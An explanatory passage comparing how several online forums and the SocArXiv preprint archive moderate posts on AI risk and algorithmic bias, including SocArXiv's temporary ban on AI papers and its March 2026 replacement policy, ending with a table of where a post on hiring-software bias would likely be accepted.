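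The moderators may have meant the rule about dismissive posts to apply only to people who hadn't read about the problem, or they may have meant it to apply to everyone. The second reading would exclude Emily Bender, who has read a great deal about the subject and considers rogue machines a fantasy.

The rule doesn't ban discussion of biased software under either meaning. But many people who put present-day harms first also say that fear of extinction is nonsense, and the rule could exclude them for saying so. It comes closest to restricting an opinion of all the written rules on these four forums. LessWrong's moderators are wary of similar posts from newcomers, but they say they want newcomers to address the existing arguments, which leaves room for a well-informed sceptic.

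"Political propaganda" is also open to interpretation. Threads on the site at that time included a comparison between racing China to build AGI and Indians helping the British to colonise India, and a prediction that a form of accelerationism would become "the ruling ideology". The moderators had either accepted these posts or not yet dealt with them, so they probably didn't treat every political argument as propaganda. They might also accept a post against biased policing software if it discussed how people lose control of AI systems. Otherwise, they could call it off topic.

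### An archive that did exclude a topic

SocArXiv, an online archive of social science preprints, imposed an actual topic ban in November 2025, when it stopped accepting most new papers about AI. Philip Cohen, the archive's director, later wrote that for about three months the moderators rejected papers that described, tested or proposed AI models, along with theories about the future of AI.

The pause had two exceptions. Authors could still submit a paper on AI that a peer-reviewed journal had accepted. The moderators would also consider, case by case, empirical social science about AI in society, such as a study of how AI affects an organisation's workers. If they rejected empirical work, its authors could appeal by email.

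The archive's volunteer moderators were receiving more papers than ever. Chatbots had written many of them, and the archive had no software to identify those papers. The moderators also had to approve every revision of a paper, and they couldn't sort new papers by subject and send them to the right specialist.

Banning a topic saves moderators a lot of time. Suppose 100 papers on AI arrive in a month and 80 of them are worthless. If a moderator needs 15 minutes to judge each paper's quality, reviewing them all takes 25 hours. Seeing that a paper is about AI takes perhaps one minute, so rejecting all 100 takes less than two hours. But the ban also excludes the 20 decent papers, which must be submitted elsewhere. When LessWrong faced its own flood of posts about AI in 2023, its moderators chose to judge quality more strictly, which treats good work better but takes more time and depends more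 on their judgement.

SocArXiv's pause probably affected writing about superintelligence more than research into present-day harms. The pause explicitly covered theories about the future of AI, whereas moderators might have accepted an empirical study of biased hiring as social science. But they could have turned away the employee's test with 500 pairs of CVs because it tested an AI model. A study based on interviews with the rejected applicants would have had a better chance.

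The archive's *AI Policy* (8 March 2026) replaced the topic ban with rules about quality and honesty. The moderators now refuse shallow papers that make big claims for a "proposed framework", and summaries of earlier research that add nothing to it, whether a person or a machine wrote them. Their warning signs include grand theories with fanciful equations and papers made up of many short sections. Authors can use AI to translate or copy-edit if they disclose it, but can't paste in AI-written paragraphs.

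Five people drafted the policy, including Cohen and Alex Hanna, who had written the essay against "end-of-humanity hype" with Bender. The policy Hanna worked on ended the ban, and the archive's stated reasons all concern poor papers and overworked moderators, so her involvement does not show that the archive wanted to keep out writing about extinction.

### Where a careful post on algorithmic bias would probably go

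Suppose a researcher writes a careful, well-sourced piece on bias in hiring software and offers it to each venue in a suitable form. The last column of the table is inferred from the venues' rules, because none of the rules mentions bias in AI systems. SocArXiv's scope comes from its *Moderation Policy* (2025).

| Venue | Stated scope | Who decides | What happens to an off-topic post | Where the piece would probably go (inferred) |
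| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LessWrong | Practically any topic | Staff moderators, then readers' votes | Few subjects are off topic; moderators leave many political posts on the personal blog | Published, on the Frontpage or the personal blog depending on the moderator |
| EA Forum | Improving the world, with a few main causes | Moderators and their helpers, then readers' votes | Policy with little connection to the main causes goes to the personal blog; moderators may remove spam | Frontpage, or the personal blog if it mainly supports a bill |
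| AI Alignment Forum | Aligning transformatively powerful AI with human values | Members and administrators | It stays on LessWrong | LessWrong only, unless it has a clear lesson for more powerful systems |
| r/ControlProblem, late 2024 | Keeping advanced AI beneficial to humanity | Volunteer moderators | It breaks the rules, so moderators can presumably remove it | Uncertain; safest if it connects bias with losing control of AI |
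| SocArXiv during the pause | Social sciences, law and education | Volunteer moderators | They reject it, and the author can appeal | Accepted if a journal had already taken it; otherwise possible only for empirical social science |
| SocArXiv since March 2026 | Social sciences, law and education | Volunteer moderators | They reject it, and the author can appeal | Accepted if it adds to social science and discloses any use of AI |
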